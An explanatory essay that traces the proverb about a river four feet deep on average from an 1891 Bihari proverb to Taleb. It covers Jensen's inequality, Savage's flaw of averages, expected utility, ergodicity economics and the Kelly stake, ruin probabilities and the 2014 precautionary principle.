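# "Never cross a river that is four feet deep on average": averages and ruin

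## Where the saying comes from and what is wrong with the average

The saying "Never cross a river that is four feet deep on average" warns that an average can look safe even when one of the outcomes being averaged is fatal. A river 20 yards wide might be 2 feet deep for 15 yards and 10 feet deep for the other 5. Its average depth would be (15 × 2 + 5 × 10) ÷ 20 = 4 feet, roughly chest height on an adult. An adult who cannot swim and trusts that figure would wade in, reach the deep stretch and drown.

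The essayist and risk analyst Nassim Nicholas Taleb made the saying famous, though the story is more than a century older than his use of it. People who repeat it may have any of three arguments in mind. The first is that harm does not rise in proportion to depth. The second is that an average over many people can be a poor guide to what one person will experience over time. The third is that ruin is a loss from which there is no recovery, so no later gain can make up for it. These arguments support different conclusions, and the differences matter most when humanity as a whole is at risk. The argument about harm and depth is the oldest and the easiest to state exactly.

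### The clerk, the stream and the statistician

In *Saying*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Garson O'Toole (2022) reports that the earliest version he has found dates from 1891. It appears in John Christian's *Behar Proverbs*, a collection from Bihar in India. Proverb no. 276 is a question: if someone had calculated the depth and worked out the average, why did the child drown? Christian gives the story behind it. A Kayath, a member of a caste of scribes, is travelling with his son and comes to a stream. He measures the depth, finds that it varies, and works out the average. The boy could ford water of that depth, so his father orders him to walk through, and he drowns.

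Christian lists the proverb under a heading that calls the Kayath "essentially a man of figures", near another proverb in which a Kayath is helpless without pen and paper. He reports that people said it sarcastically when great and elaborate efforts came to nothing or ended badly. In Bihar, then, it was more a joke about clerks and their sums than a rule for taking risks. The clerk's mistake is odder than ignorance, because he measures the stream, including the deep part, and then replaces his measurements with their average.

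Later versions leave out the child. In *Decisions under uncertainty*, a study of drilling decisions by oil and gas operators, C. Jackson Grayson (1960) has a man drown in a stream with an "average" depth of two feet. At the time, about one in nine wildcat wells (wells drilled in unproven ground) found any petroleum, and some operators took this to mean that nine wells would bring one success. Grayson answered that the ratio emerges only over a great many wells, and that an operator with limited funds may go broke before then. He uses the drowned man to illustrate this risk, in a passage quoted in Novel Investor's *Decisions Under Uncertainty by C. Jackson Grayson Jr*. Grayson therefore linked the river to ruin in print 47 years before Taleb's *The Black Swan*.

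O'Toole set out to trace the version with the shallowest stream, in which a man drowns crossing a stream six inches deep on average. *Peter's Quotations*, a popular 1977 compilation, credits the remark to W. I. E. Gates. In *Technopoly* (1992), Neil Postman made the victim a statistician and the average depth four feet. Postman was attacking the statistical ranking of groups by intelligence. He argued that even if one group has a higher average score than another, a teacher cannot assume anything from that about a particular pupil. This argument does not involve anyone taking a gamble.

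"Don't cross a river if it is four feet deep on average" comes from Taleb's *The Black Swan* (2007). The quotation collection WIST (2025) places it in chapter 10, "The Scandal of Prediction", which discusses the range of error around a forecast. A forecast of four feet that may be off by six inches calls for a different decision than one that may be off by six feet. In the book's prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb complains more broadly that forecasters' errors are enormous, and he finds it even more surprising that forecasters are unaware of this.

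In *Antifragile* (2012), Taleb replaced the river with a grandmother who spends one hour at 0°F and the next at 140°F. The average is a comfortable 70°F, but she is unlikely to survive. By *Skin in the Game* (2018), his subject had become survival itself. Econlib's *Playing the Game of Life to Avoid Losing*, a review of that book, describes Taleb's view that a society learns by selecting the people less prone to a certain class of mistakes and eliminating the others. This may be good for the society, but it does not help the person who drowns in the river.

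### Harm at the average, and average harm

An ordinary average adds up a set of numbers and divides by how many there are. The expected value does the same job for chance: it is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If an uncertain quantity X can take the values x₁, x₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

E[X] = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

The term "expected value" is a little unfortunate, since the expected value may be one that never occurs. CCCOnline's textbook chapter *Mean and Variance of a Discrete Random Variable* gives the example of World Cup soccer, where the mean is 2.36 goals a game, a total no game can have. Likewise, neither of the 20-yard river's two stretches is four feet deep.

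Now turn the river into a gamble. The water is the same depth from bank to bank, but it is muddy and the wader cannot tell how deep it is. With probability 3/4 it is 2 feet deep, and with probability 1/4 it is 10 feet. The expected depth is 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 10 = 4 feet, as before. Write f(x) for the chance of drowning in water of depth x, and suppose for simplicity that f is 0 up to five feet and 1 beyond that. There are then two calculations to choose from:

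- The harm at the average depth is f(E[X]) = f(4) = 0.
- The average harm is E[f(X)] = 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/4.

The wader needs the average harm, which means working out the harm at each depth before averaging. Averaging the depths first discards the 10-foot stretch, where the wader could drown.

Averaging first gives the right answer when the result is proportional to the quantity averaged. Suppose a builder wants to sink one post in each yard of the original river and pays only for the length of timber under water. The posts need 15 × 2 + 5 × 10 = 80 feet, the same as 20 posts at the average depth of 4 feet, so the average depth is all the builder needs to know to buy the timber. The average is useless for wading, because ten feet of water is not five times as harmful as two feet.

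The mathematical result behind this is Jensen's inequality. It applies to convex functions, whose graphs bend upward, so that a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below it. For such a function, the average of its values, E[f(X)], is at least as large as its value at the average, f(E[X]). For a concave function, which bends the other way, it is at most as large. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture applies this to projects, saying that the expected profit from a project is not the profit calculated from expected conditions. Another lecture in the course explains that the gains when things go well often fail to balance the losses when they go badly. It gives the example of a drunk weaving down a road, whose average position is the middle, where the cars miss him, but who can be hit when he strays to either side.

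Strictly speaking, the wader's risk of drowning is a step function, 0 up to a certain depth and 1 beyond it, so it is neither convex nor concave. But Jensen's inequality isn't needed for the four-foot river, because harm cannot fall below zero. If the average depth is harmless, the average harm must be at least zero, and it is greater than zero if there is any chance of a fatal depth. When the average depth is fatal, the error can run the other way. If the water is equally likely to be 1 foot or 13 feet deep, the expected depth is 7 feet, at which this wader would certainly drown, yet the actual chance of drowning is one half. The saying covers only the first error, where the average depth is safe but the river may not be.

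In the muddy river, the average is taken over possibilities, and the wader meets only one of them. In the 20-yard river at the start, and in the Kayath's stream, it is taken over places, and anyone who crosses has to pass through all of them. A wader in the 20-yard river is certain to drown, even though only a quarter of the yards are deadly, because survival depends on the deepest yard.

### The flaw of averages

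Sam Savage's *The Flaw of Averages* (2009) names the mistake and follows it through business and government. The book tells an admittedly apocryphal story of a statistician who drowns in a river three feet deep on average. Its general claim is that "Plans based on average assumptions are wrong on average." Taken literally, this is too strong, as the builder's posts show, but Savage's cases all involve the kind of uneven payoff that makes it true.

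One example is a firm that sells a perishable antibiotic. Demand averages five cartons a month, so the firm stocks five. Each unsold carton costs it $50 in spoilage, and each carton it is short costs $150 in air freight. If demand is exactly five, these costs are zero, so a manager who plugs in the average will budget nothing for them. But if demand is equally likely to be three or seven cartons, the firm loses $100 when it is three and $300 when it is seven. The loss averages $200 a month because low and high demand both add costs, and neither offsets the other.

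Another of Savage's cases resembles the 20-yard river. Ten teams develop the ten parts of a software project in parallel. Each part takes six months on average, so the boss promises the whole project in six months. But the project is finished only when its slowest part is, just as the safety of a crossing depends on the river's deepest yard. If each part has an even chance of taking less than six months, the chance that all ten do is 1 in 1,024.

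The case closest to the saying is a flood that Savage (2002) had earlier recounted in the *Harvard Business Review*. In 1997 forecasters said that the Red River would crest at 49 feet, and officials in Grand Forks, North Dakota, based their plans on that single figure. The flood did $2 billion of damage in the state and forced an estimated 50,000 people from their homes. The book simplifies the situation to two equally likely crests, 45 and 55 feet, with dikes that hold up to 50. A 45-foot crest does no damage and a 55-foot crest does $2 billion. The average crest of 50 feet would also do no damage, but the average damage is $1 billion. An official who looks only at the average crest therefore has no reason to spend anything on higher dikes, even though the average damage could justify spending up to $1 billion.

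The coin is Savage's simplification, and nobody can say how much a better forecast would have helped, though the city's communications officer thought people might have enlarged the dikes enough. But people did fix on one number even though the forecast had a wide range of probabilities around it. This answers the objection that no competent person would average the depth of a river and walk in.

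### Expected utility

Averaging damage instead of depth fixes the calculation only if damage is the right thing to average. Grayson gives an example in which money is the wrong thing to average. Two men with $20,000 each are offered a game of Russian roulette with a six-shooter. A winner receives $60,000, and a loser pays $6,000 out of his estate. The expected value in money is 5/6 × $60,000 − 1/6 × $6,000 = $49,000, which is excellent, but it counts death only as a $6,000 loss. Grayson remarks that one man might accept and the other refuse, and that some people would refuse at any price.

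The standard remedy is expected utility, which takes the same weighted average of how good or bad the outcomes are, rather than of money or another raw quantity. If u(x) measures how good outcome x is for the person choosing, expected utility is E[u(X)]. According to Grayson, Daniel Bernoulli was among the first to propose something like this, with a logarithmic curve on which each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later worked out how to derive a person's utilities from their choices among hypothetical gambles.

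In *Uncertainty Versus Risk*, a later chapter of Savage's book, a game-show contestant can keep one of two briefcases, one with $100 in it and one empty, or take $30 and go home. The briefcase is worth $50 on average, but on Bernoulli's curve a contestant who owns $10 should take the $30, because the logarithm of 40 is 3.69, while the logarithms of 10 and 110 average only 3.50. A contestant who owns $10,000 should gamble, because an empty briefcase is not as bad for a richer person.

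The wader at the muddy river can cross there or walk to a bridge. If we count a safe crossing as 0, the walk as a loss of 1, and drowning as a loss of D, then with a one in four chance of drowning, wading has an expected utility of −D/4 and walking to the bridge has −1. Wading is the better choice only if drowning is less than four times as bad as the walk, and for practically anyone it is worse than that. So maximizing expected utility, which is an average, leads to the same choice as following the saying.

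The difference between depth and harm does not justify the word "never", however. Suppose the chance of deep water is one in ten million instead of one in four, and drowning is a million times as bad as walking round. The expected loss from wading is then 0.1, compared with 1 for walking round, so wading has the higher expected utility. Anyone who still objects to wading needs a reason other than the difference between depth and harm, which the calculation already includes.

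The first argument is an objection only to averaging the wrong quantity, such as feet of water or dollars, and not to expected utility. The arguments about time and ruin go further. Taleb's case in *Skin in the Game* rests on ergodicity, which readers' notes such as *'Skin in the Game' by Nassim Nicholas Taleb* (2020) introduce by contrasting the average of one process over a long period with the average across many at once. The case from ruin treats death or bankruptcy as an absorbing barrier, a state that a process can enter but never leave. If either argument succeeds as an objection to expected utility, even a wader who has put the correct value on drowning may be using the wrong average.

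## One person over time against many people at once

### The casino and the two averages

In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb imagines 100 randomly chosen people who gamble at a casino. If the 28th goes bust, the 29th can still play, so averaging the 100 results gives a fair estimate of the casino's edge. He then imagines one person who gambles day after day. If this person goes bust on day 28, they can't play on day 29. Taleb complains that people calculate a risk from the group and then apply it to the individual.

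An ensemble average is the average result of many people, or many imagined copies of one person, who face the same gamble at once. As their number grows, this average approaches the expected value. A time average is the average result of one person who repeats the gamble over many days. A quantity is ergodic if its time average equals its expected value. The score on a die roll is ergodic, because one person who rolls 10,000 times will average about 3.5, and so will 10,000 people who roll once each.

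Now suppose that everyone draws a coin from a bag in which half the coins have two heads and half have two tails, and then keeps tossing the same coin. Across the crowd, half the tosses come up heads. But each person sees only heads or only tails, and the figure of 50% describes nobody's experience. This matches the textbook definition that *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) takes from the mathematician George Birkhoff, on which an ergodic system cannot be split into separate regions that its paths never leave. Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in such a system

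lim (1/n) × [f(x) + f(Tx) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x)] = E[f] as n → ∞

where x is the starting state, T moves the system on by one step, and f is the quantity of interest. The left side is the time average and the right side is the expected value.

### A coin that wins on average and loses over time

The best-known example in the argument over gambles comes from *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, by the physicists Peters and Gell-Mann (2014). A gambler tosses a fair coin. Heads raises her wealth by 50% and tails cuts it by 40%. Her expected wealth after one toss is (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05 times what she had, a gain of 5%.

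Suppose she starts with $100 and leaves everything in. After two tosses the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, the same as two rounds of 5% growth, yet three of the four are losses. Over a long run about half the tosses will be heads, and each pair of one head and one tail multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Her wealth is therefore multiplied by √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, a loss of about 5%.

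After 100 rounds the mean is 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131 times the stake, or about $13,150. The median gambler throws 50 heads and 50 tails and has 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005 times the stake, or 52 cents. About 14% of gamblers throw the at least 56 heads needed to come out ahead, and about 1% throw the at least 62 needed to beat the mean. The economist Roger Farmer explains in *The Peters Paradox* that the largest possible gain grows so fast that it outweighs all the likelier losses. More than half of the mean comes from the roughly one in 62,000 gamblers who throw at least 71 heads. A crowd of a thousand would probably contain nobody that lucky, and its actual average would fall far short of $13,150.

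The result depends on how the gamble repeats. If the gambler won $50 or lost $40 on every toss, however much she had, she would gain $5 a round on average, both across a crowd and over time. Peters and Gell-Mann call this additive repetition, and the original game multiplicative. Wealth is not ergodic in either game, because its expected value keeps changing. The ergodic quantity is the change in wealth per round in the additive game, and the change in the logarithm of wealth in the multiplicative one. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the law of large numbers, which applies to sums, can be used. The average change in the logarithm is ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 ≈ −0.053 a round, equivalent to the same 5% loss.

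### The Kelly stake

The coin is still worth playing for someone who can choose how much to stake. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of her wealth each time and keeps the rest aside, heads multiplies her wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f. Her long-run growth rate is

g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.1f − 0.2f²)

The growth factor is greatest when 0.1f − 0.2f² is greatest. The slope of that expression is 0.1 − 0.4f, which is zero at f = 0.25. Staking a quarter of her wealth gives a growth factor of √1.0125, a gain of about 0.6% a round. *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for any coin that gains b with probability p and otherwise loses a, which is f = [pb − (1 − p)a] ÷ ab. This is called the Kelly stake, after John Kelly, who worked on the problem in 1956.

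The table shows what happens to $100 over 100 rounds at different stakes.

| Share of wealth staked | Long-run growth per round | Median result | Mean result | Chance of ending ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | +0.47% | $159 | $186 | 82% |
| 25% (Kelly) | +0.62% | $186 | $346 | 69% |
| 50% | 0 | $100 | $1,181 | 46% |
| 100% | −5.1% | $0.52 | $13,150 | 14% |

The mean keeps rising with the stake, because every extra dollar staked has a positive expected return. A gambler who wanted only to maximize the mean would stake everything.

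Someone with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility would not, because she would maximize the average logarithm of her wealth. That means maximizing g(f), so she would also stake a quarter. Kelly arrived at the same stake without Bernoulli's assumption about what an extra dollar is worth. He thought utility "too general to shed any light on the specific problems" he was working on, as Peters recounts in *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011). Peters and Gell-Mann add that Laplace had already written the expected growth rate of wealth when he revised Bernoulli's formula, but had not noticed what it meant for a gambler over time.

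### Does the time average replace expected utility?

Peters and Gell-Mann conclude that a theory of gambles doesn't need utility, and they propose defining rationality as maximizing the growth of wealth over time. This approach later became known as "ergodicity economics". In a 2019 article in *Nature Physics*, Peters criticized expected utility theory for "an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". An expected value averages over possible worlds, but a person lives in only one of them. In his view, the average matters to her only if she belongs to a large group that pools its winnings, or if the quantity is ergodic, so that her own average over time will match it.

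Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory makes no assumption about time. It can rank gambles that one person takes only once, and nobody has to receive the average. Frank Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Leonard Savage justified the theory by starting from conditions that consistent preferences should meet, then proving that anyone who meets them chooses as if maximizing the average of some utility function. The economists are right on this point. The wader at the muddy river can give drowning a weight of one quarter without assuming that she will receive the average outcome or cross many times.

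Peters (2020) answered in the same journal with *Reply to: Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*. Peters and Adamou (2026) have since made the position more exact in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*. They show that the two theories recommend the same choices if the utility function matches the way wealth grows. The matching function is a straight line for additive games and the logarithm for multiplicative games, and they extend the match to many other kinds of growth. The time average can therefore be written as an expected utility, and the remaining disagreement is over where the utility function comes from. Peters and Adamou derive it from a person's circumstances, while most economists treat it as a fact about the person.

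Peters and Adamou still maintain that anyone who uses a different function is certain to lose utility over time. This is too strong. A gambler more cautious than Bernoulli's might stake 12.5% on the coin, and her wealth would grow by 0.47% a round, which is slower than the Kelly gambler's.

Whether she should want the faster growth is an older question. *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) compares two ways to divide her wealth between a risky asset and a safe one. To maximize growth, she puts a fraction (μ − r) ÷ σ² in the risky asset, where μ is its expected return, r the safe return and σ the volatility. To maximize expected utility, using the family of utility curves that economists use most, she puts in (μ − r) ÷ (γσ²), where γ measures her aversion to risk. The two fractions are equal when γ is 1, which corresponds to Bernoulli's logarithm. Under expected utility,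 an investor with γ = 2 should hold half as much of the risky asset as she would to maximize growth.

Paul Samuelson and Robert Merton had argued in the 1970s that not everyone should maximize growth. In a passage that Toda quotes, they describe writers whom the law of large numbers had "tempted" into replacing every utility function with the logarithm. The law does make the growth rate more predictable over T rounds, because the rate's standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. But people spend wealth, and the standard deviation of the logarithm of wealth grows in proportion to √T. After 100 rounds, 31% of gamblers who bet the Kelly stake have less than they started with, compared with 18% of those who bet half as much, so someone could reasonably prefer the smaller stake.

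Peters and Adamou would answer that, given enough time, the faster-growing plan is almost certain to end up ahead. With this coin, it takes about 3,500 rounds before a gambler who stakes a quarter of their wealth each time is 95% likely to be richer than one who stakes an eighth. At one round a week, that is 67 years.

Doctor and colleagues give an extreme example of the difficulty. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 every round and leaves her with a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies it by 10 every round, except that each round carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of dividing it by 10 to the power of 200,000. With B she has a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million, yet A has the higher average growth rate. The example counts against using growth to judge a short series of gambles. It does not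 refute growth as a long-run goal, because over a great many rounds B would wipe out almost everyone. It is equally a problem for anyone who takes Bernoulli's logarithm literally, because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Any chance of losing everything, however small, would then outweigh any prize.

Peters and Gell-Mann accept part of this limit. They regard the one-off gamble as a badly posed problem, because its outcome affects which gambles a person can take next. But they say their methods are not meant for someone who will die right after the gamble. So for a single crossing with no others to follow, the time average offers no alternative to expected utility.

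Toda also calls ergodicity economics pseudoscience, arguing that it makes few testable predictions and has no answer to a standard problem in which someone earns, spends and invests over three periods of life. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describe it as the old policy of maximizing growth "with a new metaphysical justification", and argue that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), in their *Reply*, say that Ford and Kay wrongly took the theory to apply only where no measurable uncertainty is left. They also point to laboratory experiments in which the theory's predictions differ from those of expected utility.

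### The Copenhagen experiments

If people maximize growth, they should become more cautious when they move from an additive game to a multiplicative one. On the usual scale, a person who cares only about expected money has a risk aversion of 0, and a person with logarithmic utility has a risk aversion of 1. Growth maximizers' risk aversion should rise from 0 to 1, while it should stay the same if each person has one fixed utility function.

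Meder, Rabe and colleagues tested this on 18 people in Copenhagen in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021). Participants came in on two days and started each day with 1,000 kroner, about $155. They first learned how each of a set of abstract images changed their balance. On one day, each image added or subtracted a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner, and on the other, it multiplied the balance by a factor between roughly a half and two. Participants then made 312 choices a day between pairs of gambles, each with an even chance of producing one of two images, without seeing the outcomes as they played. At the end of each day, the experimenters drew ten of the chosen gambles at random and applied the results to the balance, which was real money.

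Average risk aversion rose by 1.001 between the additive and the multiplicative day, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.17. This is very close to the predicted 1, but the estimate comes from fitting a curve to all the choices, and the most informative choices match the prediction less well. Gamblers with linear and logarithmic utility would choose differently in only 25 of the 312 pairs. In those pairs, participants took the logarithmic gambler's option 72% of the time on the multiplicative day, as predicted, but they also took it 49% of the time on the additive day, when a growth maximizer would have mostly avoided it.

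Doctor and colleagues, commenting on an early version of the study, object that it treats each choice as if the participant received its outcome, when she received only the final payment. They also suggest a simpler explanation for the caution. Multiplied amounts are harder to work out than added ones, and people tend to avoid gambles whose odds they cannot judge. Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022) ran a second experiment, reported in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, and found the extra caution only among people who had to choose under time pressure.

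*Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test so far. Peters co-wrote it, and the team registered its predictions and analysis before collecting data. They recruited 68 people, then excluded two who did not meet the entry criteria and eight who had not learned the images well enough. This time participants saw their balance change after each of 160 choices per session, and their pay was proportional to the final balance. All 58 remaining participants were more risk averse in the multiplicative session, and the change in their estimated risk aversion was closer to the predicted move from 0 to 1 than to no change.

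However, people who were more cautious than others in one session also tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.44. Both circumstances and personality seem to matter, which neither theory predicts in its pure form. A looser test by Haghani and Dewey also suggests this. Skjold and colleagues report that players in its repeated multiplicative game staked about 15% of their money on average when the Kelly stake was 20%, but that stakes varied widely between players.

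After the 2026 experiment, it is hard to argue that ergodicity economics makes no testable predictions, because it predicted two numbers that the data could have contradicted. The result is less damaging to expected utility, because Skjold and colleagues tested a version that applies one fixed curve to the balance at each choice, whereas Doctor and colleagues would apply the curve to the final payment. Participants also could not lose their own money, and the software kept their balances from moving too far. Even if people do maximize growth, it does not follow that they should.

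### Losing over time without going bust

The gambler with the 50%/40% coin never reaches zero. A hundred tails in a row would leave her with a tiny fraction of a cent, but in theory she could still recover. The gap between her two averages therefore has nothing to do with ruin, and the same is true of the gap for people who draw a two-headed or two-tailed coin from the bag.

Taleb uses "ergodic" more loosely, to describe a situation in which probabilities calculated for a group also apply to one person over time. His usual example of a situation that isn't ergodic is one with an absorbing barrier, such as bankruptcy or death. But his casino example compares 100 people gambling for one day with one person gambling for many days, so it changes both the number of people and the length of time. If all 100 gamblers came back every day until they went bust, the share still playing on day 100 would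 on average equal the lone gambler's chance of still playing. The group's figure is misleading for him because it covers one day of risk and he faces 100. In *Taleb's Curious Views On Probability*, a review of *Skin in the Game*, the statistician William Briggs says everybody already knows that a gambler who goes bust must stop, and doubts that people often confuse the two kinds of probability.

Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects by adding a barrier to a multiplicative game. If the gambler's wealth falls to a set threshold, play stops for good and she is left with some smaller sum. In their continuous-time version, her best stake is always below the Kelly stake if she could hit the threshold in the time available. For an even-money bet on a coin that lands in her favor 55% of the time, the Kelly stake is 10% of wealth. She should stake far less than that close to the threshold,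 and her best stake rises back toward 10% as her wealth grows. When play moves in separate rounds, she may do better to stake more than Kelly close to the threshold if hitting it would cost her little. Zhang and colleagues get these results by maximizing the expected logarithm of final wealth, so the extra caution comes from the barrier and requires no departure from expected utility.

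## When repeated small risks add up to ruin

Mathematically, ruin is an absorbing barrier, a state that a process can reach but never leave. A gambler who has lost everything has hit one, and so has an extinct species. Taleb first dealt with the idea as an options trader. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, he explains that his first book, *Dynamic Hedging*, was about how traders avoid the barrier, since a trader who goes bust can't continue and loses all past profits. He adds that even a tiny risk of ruin "will go to probability one over time" if the exposure is frequent.

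### Survival over many exposures

Suppose that each exposure carries the same chance p of ruin, whatever happened before. The chance of surviving one exposure is 1 − p. To survive n of them, a person must survive the first, then the second, and so on, so the chances multiply:

S(n) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, give one in ten thousand as an example of a risk that looks small each time. The chance of survival is 90% after 1,000 exposures, half after about 6,930 (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.9999), and 1% after about 46,000. Someone who took this risk every day would have an even chance of dying from it within 19 years, while someone who took it once a year would almost certainly die of another cause.

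Taleb and colleagues argue that if taking one small risk of ruin is reasonable, taking the next is equally reasonable, and a person who keeps accepting such risks will eventually be ruined. They conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

That conclusion is too strong. Take the wader who has a one in ten million chance of drowning at each crossing, and who regards drowning as a million times as bad as walking round to the bridge. If she could wade every day forever, she would be certain to drown eventually, but on average she would cross about ten million times first. She would avoid ten million walks in exchange for one drowning, which she counts as only a million walks. More generally, the chance of ruin over n exposures is never more than n times the chance in one. So if a risk is worth taking once for a certain benefit, it is also worth taking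 n times for n times the benefit. Repetition is dangerous, however, for people who treat small risks as zero. Anyone who ignores a risk of one in ten thousand will, over 6,930 exposures, have ignored an even chance of ruin.

### Risks that never add up to certainty

The chance of survival tends to zero whenever the risk per exposure stays above some fixed level, however low. If the risk shrinks, the result depends on how fast. Suppose the successive risks are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, down to 1/n². Because 1 − 1/k² equals (k − 1)(k + 1) ÷ k², most of the factors cancel when we multiply the chances of survival:

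(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/n²) = (n + 1) ÷ 2n

This tends to 1/2, so a person who faced these risks forever would have an even chance of never being ruined. With risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of survival is 1/n, which tends to zero. If the risks are independent, ruin is certain when their sum is infinite, and only then. The first series adds up to about 0.64, while the sum of the second grows without limit. A mountaineer who learns from every climb might face shrinking risks, but they would not necessarily shrink fast enough.

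Growing reserves can have the same effect. Imagine a gambler who bets one unit at a time at even money and wins 55% of her bets. Let r be the chance that her fortune ever falls one unit below its present level. Either she loses the next bet, with probability 0.45, or she wins it and later falls by two units, which has probability r² once she has won. So

r = 0.45 + 0.55r²

The solutions are 1 and 9/11. The smaller one is correct, because she gains a tenth of a unit per bet on average and has some chance of never dropping a unit below where she started. To go bust from 10 units she must fall by one unit ten times, so her chance of ever going bust is (9/11)¹⁰, or about 13%. With 20 units it is under 2%, and with a single unit it is 82%. In a fair or losing game r equals 1, and she will eventually go bust however large her reserve. Even with an edge, she will eventually go bust if she stakes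 everything every time, because her chance of surviving n bets is 0.55ⁿ. The Kelly gambler avoids this by staking only a fraction of her wealth.

The Swedish actuaries Filip Lundberg and Harald Cramér worked out the corresponding theory for insurers, beginning with Lundberg's thesis of 1903. An insurer starts with a reserve u, collects premiums steadily and pays claims that arrive at random. If premiums exceed the average claims, and very large claims are rare enough, the insurer's chance of ever going bust is at most e⁻ᴿᵘ, where R is a positive number that depends on the premiums and the claims. For the gambler, R is ln(11/9), or about 0.2. Under these conditions, a business that takes risks every day may well never fail. The exponential bound breaks down when claims have fat tails, so that a single extreme claim can dominate the total, and extra reserves then reduce the risk of ruin much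 less.

### A million dollars a shot

In *Skin in the Game*, Taleb imagines someone playing Russian roulette with a six-shooter for a million dollars a shot. A naive cost-benefit analysis gives an 83% chance of winning and an expected return of $833,333 per shot. But a player who keeps going will eventually die, and Taleb calls the expected return of repeated play "not computable".

Anyone can compute the expected winnings after deciding what happens to the money when the player dies. Suppose that death forfeits all the winnings. A player who commits to n shots then has a (5/6)ⁿ chance of collecting n million dollars, so the expected winnings are n(5/6)ⁿ million dollars.

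| Shots | Chance of survival | Winnings if alive | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | $1 million | $833,333 |
| 5 | 40% | $5 million | $2.01 million |
| 6 | 33% | $6 million | $2.01 million |
| 10 | 16% | $10 million | $1.62 million |
| 25 | 1% | $25 million | $262,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 83 million | $100 million | $1.21 |

Five and six shots give the same expected winnings, and every shot after the sixth lowers them, so even someone who cared only about expected money would stop. If the player's heirs could keep the winnings, the expected total for endless play would be 5/6 + (5/6)² + … = 5 million dollars.

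Both sums leave out the value of the player's life. Suppose she values it at V million dollars and has already won w million, which she will forfeit if she dies. Another shot has a 5/6 chance of adding a million and a 1/6 chance of costing her w + V million, so it is worth taking only if w + V is less than 5. Someone who values her life at more than $5 million should refuse the first shot. Taleb's example therefore counts against an analyst who includes the prize money but not the loss of the player's life, as in Grayson's version of the game, but expected utility already gives the right advice.

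Taleb had used Russian roulette earlier, in *Fooled by Randomness*, to make a different point, that we should judge a decision by the other ways it could have turned out and not by its result alone. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, quotes the passage, in which a bored tycoon offers $10 million to anyone who will play once. A 25-year-old who played every year would have about a 1% chance of reaching 50. Out of a thousand such players, about ten would survive and be extremely rich, and people who met only those ten might mistake the game for a good career.

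### The 2014 precautionary principle

Taleb, Rupert Read, Raphael Douady, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam turned the argument about ruin into a rule for public policy. Their rule is a version of the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting before science has settled whether something is dangerous. Under it, nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe worldwide harm to health or the environment without near-certainty that it is safe. The people proposing the action must supply the evidence.

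Their case for the rule depends on how they measure harm. They add up the destruction over the whole time it lasts, so they count permanent harm as infinite. Multiplied by any probability above zero, the expected harm is still infinite, while they take the possible gains to be finite. No gain can then balance the risk, and cost-benefit analysis stops being useful. The same is true if the best estimate of the probability is zero but might be wrong. On this view, people who distrust climate models should want more caution, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely.

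Taleb and colleagues confine the principle to risks that are both systemic, meaning that the harm can spread through the whole system, and fat-tailed. Wealth is their example of a fat-tailed quantity, since one person can be richer than the poorest two billion people combined, whereas nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. Close connections between the parts of a system can fatten the tails, as they did in 2008, when failures cascaded from one financial firm to another. For other risks, they recommend ordinary risk management. They therefore reject the criticism that the principle would stop people from crossing the road, since a pedestrian who misjudges the traffic doesn't cause everyone else to do the same.

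They apply the distinction to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. A nuclear accident can do great damage, but scientists have studied the risks extensively, and the harm from local use is much smaller than global in scale. They therefore think governments can weigh the costs and benefits of small amounts of nuclear power, but would invoke the principle against very large amounts. Modified crops can breed with wild plants, and nobody can then recall the new genes. By 2014 almost 90% of the corn and 94% of the soybeans in the United States were genetically modified, so a hidden effect on health could reach a great many people. In traditional breeding, the authors argue, change happens locally and harmful varieties die out before they spread.

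This explains how harm from a modified crop could spread, but not how it could become an irreversible global catastrophe. The authors would answer that nobody can predict the route in a complex system, and that evidence of ruin comes too late to be useful. They are right that a clean record proves little. If the crops carried a one in ten thousand chance of catastrophe each year, there would still be a 99.8% chance of twenty years without one.

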